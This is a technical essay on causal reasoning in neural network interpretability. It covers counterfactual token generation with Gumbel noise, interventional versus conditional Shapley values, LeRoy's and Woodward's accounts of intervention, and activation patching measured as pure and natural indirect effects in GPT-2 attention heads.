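### Are weights constants or variables?

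In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) include a language model's weights, logits and tokens among its endogenous variables. Knowledge editing, in which a researcher rewrites some weights to change one fact, therefore counts as an intervention in their framework. LeRoy would call it a comparison of two models.

We can describe an edit to a network's weights by treating them as either variables or constants. But each weight in a trained network has only one value, so it can't be correlated with anything, and the weights are ancestors of every token the model produces. Treating them as variables therefore doesn't help us decide which activation affects which. It is simpler to treat them as constants unless someone proposes to change them.

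### Where real noise enters

A language model usually does have independent noise in one place, the choice of the next token. After the network computes a probability for each possible token, the software draws one at random, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, build a structural causal model of this process in which the prompt and the sampler's noise are independent exogenous variables. To write the draw as an equation, both they and Ravfogel and colleagues use a method called the Gumbel-max trick:

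next token = the token with the largest value of (logit + noise)

Each token gets an independent noise value drawn from a Gumbel distribution. With this distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it.

With the noise written out, we can work out what a model would have generated if an earlier word had been different. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model outputs that its favourite colour is blue and that blue is the colour of the sea. If we replace "blue" with "purple" and generate the rest with fresh noise, the output might be a thank-you for asking and a question about the user's favourite colour. This shows only what can follow "purple". To see how this particular answer would have gone, we reuse the original noise, and the output continues that purple is the colour of lavender.

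Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator so that they can replay it. Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text and draw noise values that would have produced it. They used this to test how cleanly several editing methods work. One edit changed GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They had the original model continue 500 unrelated sentence openings from Wikipedia, then regenerated each continuation with the edited model and the recovered noise. A clean edit should have left the text nearly unchanged. The method behind this edit did best of those they tested, but it still produced an edit distance of 10–15% between the old and new text. Part of that difference arises because one changed token changes the input for all later ones.

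The results also depend on how the sampler uses its noise. Suppose a model gives three tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36. One sampling method divides the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in order, then draws a number from that range. A draw of 0.7 gives B before the intervention, because B covers 0.5 to 0.8. Afterwards B covers 0.1 to 0.64, so the same draw gives C. With the Gumbel-max trick, a run that produced B would still do so with the same noise, because B and C became more likely by the same factor and A became less likely.

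Both samplers produce exactly the right probabilities before and after the intervention, so no amount of sampling could distinguish them, yet they give different answers about what would have happened in this run. Ravfogel and colleagues justify their choice mainly by its long use in research on human decisions. That seems unnecessary for a deployed model, because the sampler is software and its code shows which answer is right. The justification matters more when no sampler produced the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise for students' writing by treating a language model as a stand-in for the student, so the noise there is a modelling device.

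Sampling noise gives each token a source of variation that its logits don't share, as Hausman's criterion requires. Since each token becomes part of the next input, the noise also works like a small randomised experiment on later activations. But the noise enters only after the logits, so the activations within a single pass from input to logits still have no noise of their own.

### An input that always equals another

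The simplest case of an exogenous variable affecting an endogenous one is an input affecting the output. Even here, knowing the whole function doesn't end the argument when the inputs are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the function

f(x1, x2) = x1

where x1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and x2 always equals x1. Does x2 matter to the output?

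Many researchers would answer with Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. We add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average these changes over all possible orders. To calculate the expected output when we know only some of the inputs, we have to fill in the rest, and there are two common ways to do that.

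The conditional method fills in the unknown inputs from cases that match the known ones. The interventional, or marginal, method sets the known inputs and fills in the unknown ones from the whole dataset, ignoring any correlation between the two groups. The expected outputs for the input x1 = x2 = 1 are as follows.

| Known inputs | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
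| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional method, x2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The value for x1 is also 1/4. Under the interventional method, the value is 0 for x2 and 1/2 for x1.

Janzing and colleagues argue that 0 is right. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers the algorithm receives as input. The real properties may influence one another in ways we don't know, but the numbers influence only the output, and we can change one while leaving the others alone. In Pearl's terms, the interventional average is the expected output after we intervene on the known inputs.

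Practitioners have largely adopted this view. SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, was originally meant to compute conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues considered the interventional values better than the conditional ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of SHAP's version for decision trees use the interventional method by default.

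### The defence of the conditional answer

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that treating correlated inputs as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. This seems overstated for linear models. In a linear model, an input's interventional score is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the mean, which describes exactly what the function does. The score is wrong only if the goal was to compute the conditional score.

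The objection is stronger for complex networks. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024), who favours the interventional method, gives the example of a model whose inputs are a person's age and whether they have a driving licence. Filling in the inputs separately can produce a licensed driver under 16. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be meaningless.

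Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that this causes real errors. They trained models to detect unusual cases in data with 20 features. In ordinary cases all 20 features roughly agreed, and in unusual cases the first five disagreed with the rest. The models were 100% accurate. A correct explanation of an unusual case should score those five features highest, but the interventional method failed to do so in about a quarter of cases when the data had the least noise, and in about two thirds when they had the most. This is the best evidence against the interventional method, because the method mixes features from different cases and so creates the disagreements that the models were trained to detect.

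Their other main example is less convincing. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The new network's predictions matched the old one's on 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex was zero, while the conditional method gave similar explanations for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional scores can hide a bias.

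But the second network may really have stopped using the input for sex and started using other inputs that carry the same information. If so, zero is the correct value for that input's effect on the output, but it doesn't show whether the network treats men and women differently.

Conditional scores are the same for any two models that agree on all the data. This is a weakness for causal purposes, although Frye and colleagues count it as a strength. If x1 always equals x2, the functions f = x1 and f = x2 have identical conditional scores, even though they use different inputs. The same problem arose with the two small networks that no recording could distinguish.

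### Can both answers be right?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on what we want to know. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know how the bank's model works. In a test on data from a lending site, they ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score and changed the top ones to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much more than following the other ranking did. This is unsurprising, because for a model of this type the interventional score measures almost the same thing as the test.

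A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the patients, not the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did, because it also gives credit to genes the model didn't use. When they instead trained a model to spread its weights over correlated genes, the interventional scores reflected the correlations better, so part of the problem was the choice of model.

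*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise treats the two methods as answers to different questions, which coincide only when the inputs are independent. Only the interventional score is a causal claim about the network, because it describes what changing an input would do to the output. The conditional score describes what we can predict about the output from an input's value.

Rozenfeld explains the problem with reading the conditional score causally. If x1 caused x2 in the world, x1 should get credit for everything that follows from it, which in Janzing's example would be the full 1/2. If x2 caused x1, x2 should get the 1/2. The conditional score gives each input 1/4, which is the average of its credit in the two cases. At most one of these cases can be true, and neither is true if x1 and x2 have a common cause.

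### Indirect effects between inputs

The interventional method can also miss effects that one input has through another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status affects education, and both affect the job a person gets, but the network takes all three as separate inputs with no causal links between them. Setting status therefore leaves education and job role unchanged.

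In a made-up example that leaves out job role, a network's predicted income rises by 4 for each unit of education and doesn't depend directly on status. In the world, one unit of status raises education by half a unit. Status therefore has a direct effect of 0 on predicted income and an indirect effect of 2. The network's wiring contains only the direct effect, so a regulator checking the wiring to see whether status affects predicted income would get the answer 0, even though children from richer families would receive higher predictions because of their families.

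Reddy and colleagues solve this by adding connections between the inputs, following a causal graph supplied by the researcher. During training, the network also learns to predict education from status, with a penalty when its prediction differs from the recorded value. Setting status then changes education too, and the researcher can measure the effects separately. The method assumes that whatever the supplied graph includes is correct, and that no unobserved variable influences two of the inputs. It therefore measures the effects of a modified network that includes a model of the world, and doesn't reveal anything hidden in the original wiring.

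*RelShap* (2026) makes a smaller change for cases where one input, A, fully determines another, B. It fills in B whenever A is known, but doesn't fill in A when B is known. In a linear model, this moves half of B's credit to A.

How much such corrections matter depends on how the inputs are related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows this for a linear model with two inputs. The causal score equals the conditional score if the inputs affect each other, and the interventional score if they only share a common cause, because setting one input then doesn't change the other.

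Two units in the same hidden layer always have common causes, since earlier layers feed both, and neither unit feeds the other. So for hidden units, the wiring settles the dispute in favour of the interventional answer. If two units always agree but only one connects to later layers, the other has no effect. Confirming this by experiment, however, requires changing one unit without changing the other, which puts the network in a state that no input would produce.

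## When does changing an internal variable have one definite effect?

In the small network with h = x1 + x2 and y = 2h + 3x2, overwriting h with a value one unit higher raises y by 2, whatever the inputs are. Most people who study causes can't set a variable directly. An economist studying the effect of higher prices has to wait for a tax, a bad harvest or a rise in wages, and each of these may also affect the outcome in other ways. The same difficulty arises in the network if we can change h only through its inputs, because x2 also affects y directly.

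Raising x1 by 1 raises h by 1 and y by 2. Raising x2 by 1 also raises h by 1, but it raises y by 5, because x2 adds another 3 through the bypass path. If we raise x1 by 2 and lower x2 by 1, h still rises by 1, but y falls by 1. With the right changes to x1 and x2, a one-unit rise in h can accompany any change in y.

### LeRoy's criterion

In *Implementation-Neutral Causation*, LeRoy (2015) calls causation "implementation neutral" when every change to the exogenous variables that produces a given change in the cause has the same effect on the outcome. The effect then doesn't depend on how someone changes the cause.

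In his later paper, LeRoy gives a test based on paths. An endogenous variable y1 causes another, y2, in this sense only if every exogenous influence on y1 reaches y2 through y1 alone. In the small network, x1 meets this condition and x2 doesn't, so h is not an implementation-neutral cause of y. If the output equation were y = 2h, both inputs would meet the condition, and any way of raising h by one unit would raise y by 2.

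LeRoy shows that in a linear model with independent exogenous variables, the slope of a fitted line equals the causal coefficient if causation is implementation neutral. In the small network, the fitted slope is an average of 2 and 5, weighted by how much of the variance of h each input supplies in the data. The slope was 3.5 because each input supplied half of the variance. When x2 has a variance of 4, it supplies four fifths of the variance of h, and the slope becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4.

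### Conditional causation

When the criterion fails, one variable can still cause another if the confounders are held constant. LeRoy calls this conditional causation. In the small network, h causes y conditional on x2, with a coefficient of 2.

He gives the example of a family choosing between an expensive private university and a cheaper public one. The family's income affects the choice and also directly affects the child's later earnings. The private university has no single effect on earnings, because the effect depends on whether the student attends because of a scholarship or because the family is richer. But this family knows its own income, so it only needs the conditional effect, which is the effect of the choice at that income.

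LeRoy allows only exogenous variables to be held constant in this way. An equation determines each endogenous variable, so holding the variable constant would contradict its equation. This restriction matters little in the small network, where we can hold x2 constant and still change h by changing x1, but it matters much more in a transformer.

### The dispute over deleting an equation

LeRoy developed his criterion partly in opposition to the Cowles Commission, the research institute whose economists worked out the theory of structural models in the 1940s. To find the effect of h on y, those economists would delete the equation h = x1 + x2, treat h as exogenous, and set it to different values.

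LeRoy objects that the model then changes with each question, because asking about a different variable requires deleting a different equation. He thinks causal analysis is coherent only if we define the model independently of the interventions we plan to study. He accepts the Cowles procedure where causation is implementation neutral, but argues that where causation is conditional, deleting an equation suppresses the effect's dependence on the confounders.

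That description doesn't quite fit the small network, where the deletion removes the dependence of h on x2 but keeps the term 3x2. The remaining coefficient of h is 2, the same as LeRoy's conditional coefficient. The two sides therefore agree on the number but disagree about whether we may call it the effect of h.

The practice goes back to a 1943 article by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, quotes his example of a government that wants to keep national income at a chosen level. Haavelmo adds government spending to the income equation, lets it adjust to whatever consumers and investors do, and leaves the consumption and investment equations unchanged. In 1960, the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this to "wiping out" the income equation, which became the basis of Pearl's definition of an intervention.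 Much of LeRoy's criticism doesn't apply to Haavelmo's original version, because it adds a term without deleting anything.

Pearl argues that only this procedure gives a coefficient a meaning of its own. Economists write a model one equation at a time. When they write y = 2h + 3x2, the 2 can stand for the result of an experiment in which someone controls h. It can't stand for the slope of a fitted line, because that slope also depends on the other equation and on how the inputs vary.

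Pearl also addresses the worry that real actions have side effects. If a policy meant to change one variable also changes others, he says we should ask about the effect of the whole policy, not of that variable alone. In the small network, setting h one unit higher has a definite effect of 2, and raising x2 by one unit has a definite effect of 5. LeRoy's ambiguity arises only when someone asks about h but has in mind an unspecified change to the inputs.

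The economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto defend Haavelmo on slightly different grounds. Their *Econometric Approach to Causality* (2023) separates conditioning on a variable from fixing it. In the small network, the output is y = 2h + U, where U = 3x2 is everything else that affects y. Conditioning means selecting the runs in which h has a certain value, and it gives the fitted slope of 3.5. Fixing means changing h without changing U, and it gives a slope of 2. They call fixing a mental construct because an economist doesn't observe U. Their *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo* (2014) treats departing from the original model as part of what a causal question means, because it defines causal parameters by hypothetical models that vary some inputs and hold all the others fixed.

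In their diagrams, Heckman and Pinto keep the arrows that lead into the fixed variable and split the arrows that lead out of it. Pearl maintains that the resulting equations are the same as his, but the diagrams fit a neural network well. When a researcher overwrites h, the network can still compute its own value of h from the inputs, and the later layers receive a different value.

### Why transformer components fail the criterion

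Whatever a transformer component reads also stays in the residual stream, so anything in the prompt that influences the component can also affect the output without passing through it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) lists these bypass paths. An MLP layer has one, the stream it reads. An attention head has that path and also paths through the other heads in its layer, which read the same stream and add their own outputs. The residual stream therefore gives every component what statisticians call a "recanting witness", a variable that lies both on the path under study and on a route around it.

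LeRoy's criterion thus fails for almost any component, and conditional causation doesn't solve the problem. In the small network, the input x1 affects the output only through h, but a transformer component normally has no such input. Every word that influences the component is also a confounder, so holding the confounders constant holds the component constant too.

The exceptions are sets of activations that carry all influence from earlier layers to the output. In Asiaee's network of whole layers, where X feeds H1, H1 feeds H2 and H2 feeds Y, anything that changes H2 affects the output through H2, so H2 is an implementation-neutral cause of Y. The same holds for a transformer's entire residual stream, at all token positions, between two layers. But replacing the entire stream with its value from another prompt only reproduces the output for that prompt, so we learn nothing about what the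 separate parts do.

### A patch as an added exogenous variable

LeRoy himself suggests a way out. He says that a model can represent any conceivable intervention if it includes exogenous "shift variables". For a transformer, we can add one such variable, s, to the equation for the stream:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output + s

In an ordinary run, s is 0. To patch the MLP layer with its output from another prompt, we set s to that output minus the layer's output on the present prompt. This leaves every equation in place, and s plays the same role as government spending in Haavelmo's example. It affects the final logits only through the stream at that point, so the prompt and the value of s determine a single definite change in the logits.

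This answers the objection about deletion, but the component still isn't an implementation-neutral cause. The prompt still reaches the output by both routes, and we have only added another influence on the stream, one with no bypass. The patch shows what a change at this place does while everything upstream stays the same. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a different prompt changes the component needs the 5, not the 2.

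The effect of s is also definite only for a given prompt. In the small network this doesn't matter, because the effect is 2 for every input. LeRoy warns that in nonlinear models it may be impossible to say how one variable depends on another without also stating the values of several more. Transformers are highly nonlinear, so a patch can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. Separately, a patch may combine activations that no prompt would produce together, so it may not be a fair test.

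### Mediation analysis in language models

Activation patching takes its theory from mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives some patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug therefore affects the illness indirectly through the aspirin and directly through its own chemistry.

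Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators between the prompt and the next word. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that", after which GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the rise divided by the starting value, here about 92.6.

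To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept the "nurse" prompt and gave the neuron its activation from the "man" prompt. To find the direct effect, they used the "man" prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" activation. A researcher can run every combination in a network, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Much of the theory of mediation concerns the assumptions needed to get around that limitation.

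For attention heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects added up to nearly the total effect. This surprised them, because only linear models guarantee such a sum. Their explanation was that patching a head changed the output by about the same amount whether the rest of the network was processing the original prompt or the altered one. When the two amounts differ, the head has two effects, and a researcher has to choose which to report.

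### Two indirect effects and their difference

Vaidyanathan and colleagues worked out what each choice measures. Researchers usually call one prompt clean and the other corrupted. Let m1 be the component's output on the clean prompt and m0 its output on the corrupted one. Let b1 and b0 be what the bypass carries on the same two prompts. The result Y, such as the difference between two logits, is a function of both. There are four possible runs:

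- Y(m1, b1) is the ordinary clean run.
- Y(m0, b0) is the ordinary corrupted run.
- Y(m1, b0) is the corrupted run with the component's clean output patched in, which researchers call denoising.
- Y(m0, b1) is the clean run with the component's corrupted output patched in, which they call noising.

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE):

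PIE = Y(m1, b0) − Y(m0, b0)

NIE = Y(m1, b1) − Y(m0, b1)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(m1, b1) − Y(m0, b1) − Y(m1, b0) + Y(m0, b0)

So NIE = PIE + interaction. The names are easy to confuse because Vig and colleagues, following Pearl, used "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the PIE. The definitions above follow the 2026 paper.

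The same four runs give the total effect, Y(m1, b1) − Y(m0, b0). It is the sum of the PIE, the interaction, and a pure direct effect, Y(m0, b1) − Y(m0, b0), which is the effect of changing only the bypass.

Three simple functions show how much the two indirect effects can differ. In each, m and b are both 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt.

| Output | Neither raised | Only m raised | Only b raised | Both raised | PIE | NIE | Interaction |
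|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2m + 3b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| y = max(m, b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = m × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The linear function is the same as the small network, where h corresponds to m and x2 to b. Its PIE and NIE are both 2, and LeRoy's value of 5 is the total effect of raising x2 while x1 stays at 0.

In the maximum network, the component can produce the full output alone, so denoising gives an effect of 1. The bypass can also produce the full output alone, so removing the component from the clean run (noising) changes nothing, and a researcher who used only noising would dismiss the component. In the product network, the component produces no output unless the bypass is also at 1. Denoising therefore has no effect, although noising removes the whole output, so a researcher who used only denoising would miss the component's role.

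### Is the pure effect really pure?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the PIE as the effect that flows only through the component. They say that researchers assumed activation patching measured the PIE, but that noising mixes the interaction into the measurement.

The word "pure" is misleading, because denoising holds the bypass at its value from the corrupted prompt rather than removing it. Noising likewise holds the bypass at its value from the clean prompt. If we swap the labels "clean" and "corrupted", the PIE and the NIE trade places with their signs reversed, and the interaction stays the same. Nothing in the network makes one prompt the natural baseline, so neither effect is more the component's own than the other.

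In LeRoy's terms, both are conditional effects, with the confounders held at different values. The interaction is the difference between them, so it measures how far the component is from having one definite effect on this pair of prompts.

Medicine has long faced the same situation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention research on stomach infections in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Reporting the effect at each age is more useful than looking for a single effect with age taken out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly recommend treating the interaction as information instead of trying to eliminate it. Measuring the interaction takes one extra run per component, because a researcher who has already noised a component needs only the denoised run.

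### Why similar prompts hide the interaction

For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and the average curvature of the later layers over the region between the four runs. If the later layers act as a linear function over that region, the curvature is 0 and so is the interaction, however different the prompts are.

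Take y = m × b again. If m and b both go from 1 to 2, the PIE is 1, the NIE is 2 and the interaction is 1. If both go only from 1 to 1.1, the PIE is 0.1, the NIE is 0.11 and the interaction is 0.01. Making the changes ten times smaller cuts the interaction from the same size as the PIE to a tenth of it, so the experiment barely shows the nonlinearity even though the function is the same.

This may explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction among attention heads. Their prompts for that experiment differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he".

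Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the idea by ranking all of a model's attention heads by NIE and by PIE, then computing the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ in one word that is singular in one prompt and plural in the other, the correlation was 0.996.

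The correlation was much lower for indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model has to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the corrupted prompt replaced the names with new ones and repeated none of them. In another task, where the model has to complete a span of years with a year later than the first, the correlation was 0.513 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

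The gap between 0.996 and 0.15 shouldn't be attributed to the prompts alone, because the two figures come from different tasks and models. A fairer comparison keeps both constant. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names.

However, choosing similar prompts as a remedy can hide the heads that react to a repeated name, which the prompts with new names are meant to expose. When both prompts repeat a name, these heads' activations change less. All four known induction heads are in this group, and noising would rank them outside the top 26.

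### Heads with two different effects

Heads that matter also change rank, so the low rank correlation is not due only to the many heads with almost no effect, which it counts as much as the others. The table shows the effects of four heads of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each effect is a change in the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, and the ranks are out of 144. L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

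| Head | Role in earlier research | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name to the output | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |

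L9H9 resembles the component in the maximum network. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run moves the prediction strongly towards the right name, but a clean run performs almost as well without it. Researchers associate this pattern with backup heads, which do similar work. L5H5 is more like the component in the product network. Its clean output does almost nothing in a corrupted run, because its effect depends on other heads responding to the repetition at the same time.

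L9H6 is the most awkward case because its two effects have opposite signs. It is the second most helpful head in the model by one measure and the third most harmful by the other. "L9H6 helps the model find the right name" is true when the rest of the network is processing the corrupted prompt and false when it is processing the clean one, so the statement is a causal claim only if it specifies the prompt.

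Averages also hide differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit that earlier researchers had identified for this task, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its mean.

### Adding up the effects of several components

Researchers often patch components one at a time and use the scores to choose a group. This assumes that the separate effects predict the joint effect, which they may not. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of single neurons on gender bias summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together gave 112.3. The second figure equals the total effect, because patching everything leaves no unpatched path from input to output.

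The effects of attention heads were much closer to additive in their experiments. The sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and the data. But they patched the heads using prompts that differed by one pronoun, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found large interactions between groups of heads when the prompts were less alike.

Patching the circuit's 26 heads in clean runs of the name task with outputs from the corrupted prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Patching all 144 heads, including those 26, lowered it by only 3.68, because the effect of the other 118 depended on whether the circuit was intact. Patching those 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already patched. They had therefore been pushing the model towards the right name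 in the first case and the wrong name in the second.

A group of components can therefore lack a definite effect, just as a single component can. Measuring every interaction isn't feasible, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups can have interactions that don't appear in any of their smaller subsets. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hope to narrow the search by first sorting heads by function. This worked for the name task because earlier researchers had already described the heads' roles by hand.

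### Compiled models contain almost no interaction

To check whether a patching method finds the right components, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. One source is Tracr, which compiles short human-written programs into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a public collection. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs.

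This is because Tracr stores each variable of the program in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Most operations never combine a component's output with anything else that the change of input affects, so the effects of the component and its bypass add up, as they do in the small network. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this separation.

On those 99 programs, noising and denoising give the same answer, so a method can pass the test without encountering the problem that makes them differ in GPT-2. The remaining 30 programs are a harder test because an interaction can arise when an operation uses two quantities that both depend on the changed input, for example to compare two counts. Even in these programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output.

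## What must an intervention be like to reveal a cause?

A doctor who wants to know whether high blood pressure causes strokes could give patients a drug that lowers it. This is a good test only if the drug doesn't affect the risk of stroke in any other way. Overwriting an activation is a similar test, and it needs similar safeguards before the change in output can show what the activation ordinarily does.

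### Woodward's four conditions

James Woodward set out such safeguards in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention on X must meet four conditions:

1. It changes X. A drug that leaves blood pressure alone shows nothing about the effects of blood pressure.
2. It overrides the usual causes of X, so that X depends only on the intervention. While the drug is working, weight and anxiety no longer affect the patient's blood pressure.
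3. It affects Y only through X. The drug must not also thin the blood, which would prevent some strokes by another route.
4. It is independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X. Doctors must not give the drug mainly to non-smokers, who have fewer strokes anyway.

X then counts as a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. In Deaton's railway example, the earthquake fails the third condition because it made people poorer in ways other than by destroying stations.

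The conditions don't mention human beings, so a natural event can qualify as an intervention. Some older theories in this tradition relied on the idea of a free agent, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an inadequate basis. An intervention also doesn't have to be feasible. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, remark that moving the Moon to show that its position causes eclipses would be extremely difficult, but we know what moving it would mean. They find it much harder to say what would count as an intervention on a country's gross national product, because it is unclear which policies, if any, directly affect only that.

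### Modularity

Pearl's definition of an intervention assumes modularity, which means that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. If a drug that lowered blood pressure also changed how arteries respond to pressure, the results in treated patients wouldn't show what blood pressure does in untreated ones.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that many causal systems aren't modular. One of her examples is a carburettor, the part of an older car engine that mixes fuel with air. Fuel reaches its chamber by two routes, and the shape of the chamber helps determine how much each route contributes. Reshaping the chamber to change one of these relationships changes the other too. Engineers choose such designs because a part that does several jobs saves space and material. Both relationships are still causal, so Cartwright concludes that causation doesn't require modularity.

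Daniel Hausman and Woodward defend modularity as the criterion for separate mechanisms. They argue that if two equations describe distinct mechanisms, it must be possible in principle to interfere with one mechanism and not the other. If that is impossible even in principle, the equations don't yet describe the causal structure correctly.

This defence comes close to making modularity true by definition, since it treats every counterexample as a badly drawn model. But setting a variable is different from rewriting a law, and the carburettor is a much weaker counterexample if we only need to set variables. A mechanic could raise the fuel level in the chamber with a syringe, without reshaping anything.

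A transformer is modular for edits to activations but not for edits to weights. An MLP layer applies the same weights at every token position, so editing them changes the equations for its output at all positions together. Overwriting the layer's output at one position leaves the equations at every other position unchanged.

Definitions can also tie variables together. In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, the hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else must add up to 24. Nobody can change one alone, so we can't separate the effect of more exercise on health from the effect of less work or sleep. Similarly, an attention head gives a weight to each position it draws on, and the weights add up to 1, so drawing more on "keys" means drawing less on other words. A researcher can overwrite one weight alone, but this puts the head in a state the network never produces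 by itself.

### The charge of circularity

Woodward's definitions of cause and intervention depend on each other, but he argues that this circularity isn't vicious. To test whether X causes Y, we need causal knowledge about the intervention and about routes to Y that avoid X, but we don't need to know already whether X affects Y. His argument is fair as long as we can get the causal knowledge we do need without looking at the result of the experiment.

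*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) opens with a dialogue in which Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Their variances and covariance happen to match those of the rain and the wheat crop at the start of Hoover's test. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution.

After Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so Sofia tells him he hasn't set it to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5 and A is always 1. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

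Her prediction couldn't have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on just B only if A stayed the same. Someone who believed that B causes A could also accept the third result, by claiming that Omar had interfered with A while setting B.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this trap is hard to avoid. They list requirements for matching real actions to the interventions in a model, including these four:

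- An action whose results match the model's prediction for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- One action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates dependences that the model's arrows rule out doesn't count as an intervention.

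Each requirement sounds reasonable, but together they lead to Sofia's position. Suppose some action counts as setting B to 5. By the last requirement, its results contain no dependence that the arrows rule out, so some intervention in the model, perhaps one that alters several variables at once, predicts exactly these results. If we add this intervention to the ones under consideration, the action counts as that intervention by the first requirement, and still counts as setting B to 5 by the third. By the second requirement, the model must make the same prediction for both. So the action can count as setting B to 5 only if its results match the model's prediction for setting B to 5. On this reading, every model that fits the recorded data passes every experiment.

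To avoid this problem, we have to give up at least one requirement. We could, for example, count only interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes, as Woodward's second condition demands. Jørgensen and colleagues show how this restriction lets an experiment refute a model of cholesterol and heart disease. In their simplified version, a score for heart disease is on average 2 × LDL − HDL, where LDL and HDL are two kinds of cholesterol that vary independently with equal variance. A model that contains only total cholesterol fits the recorded data with a slope of 1/2. Raising LDL by one unit raises total cholesterol by one unit and the score by 2, not the predicted 1/2, which refutes the model. Without the restriction, a defender of the model could reply that the experiment must also have affected heart disease directly.

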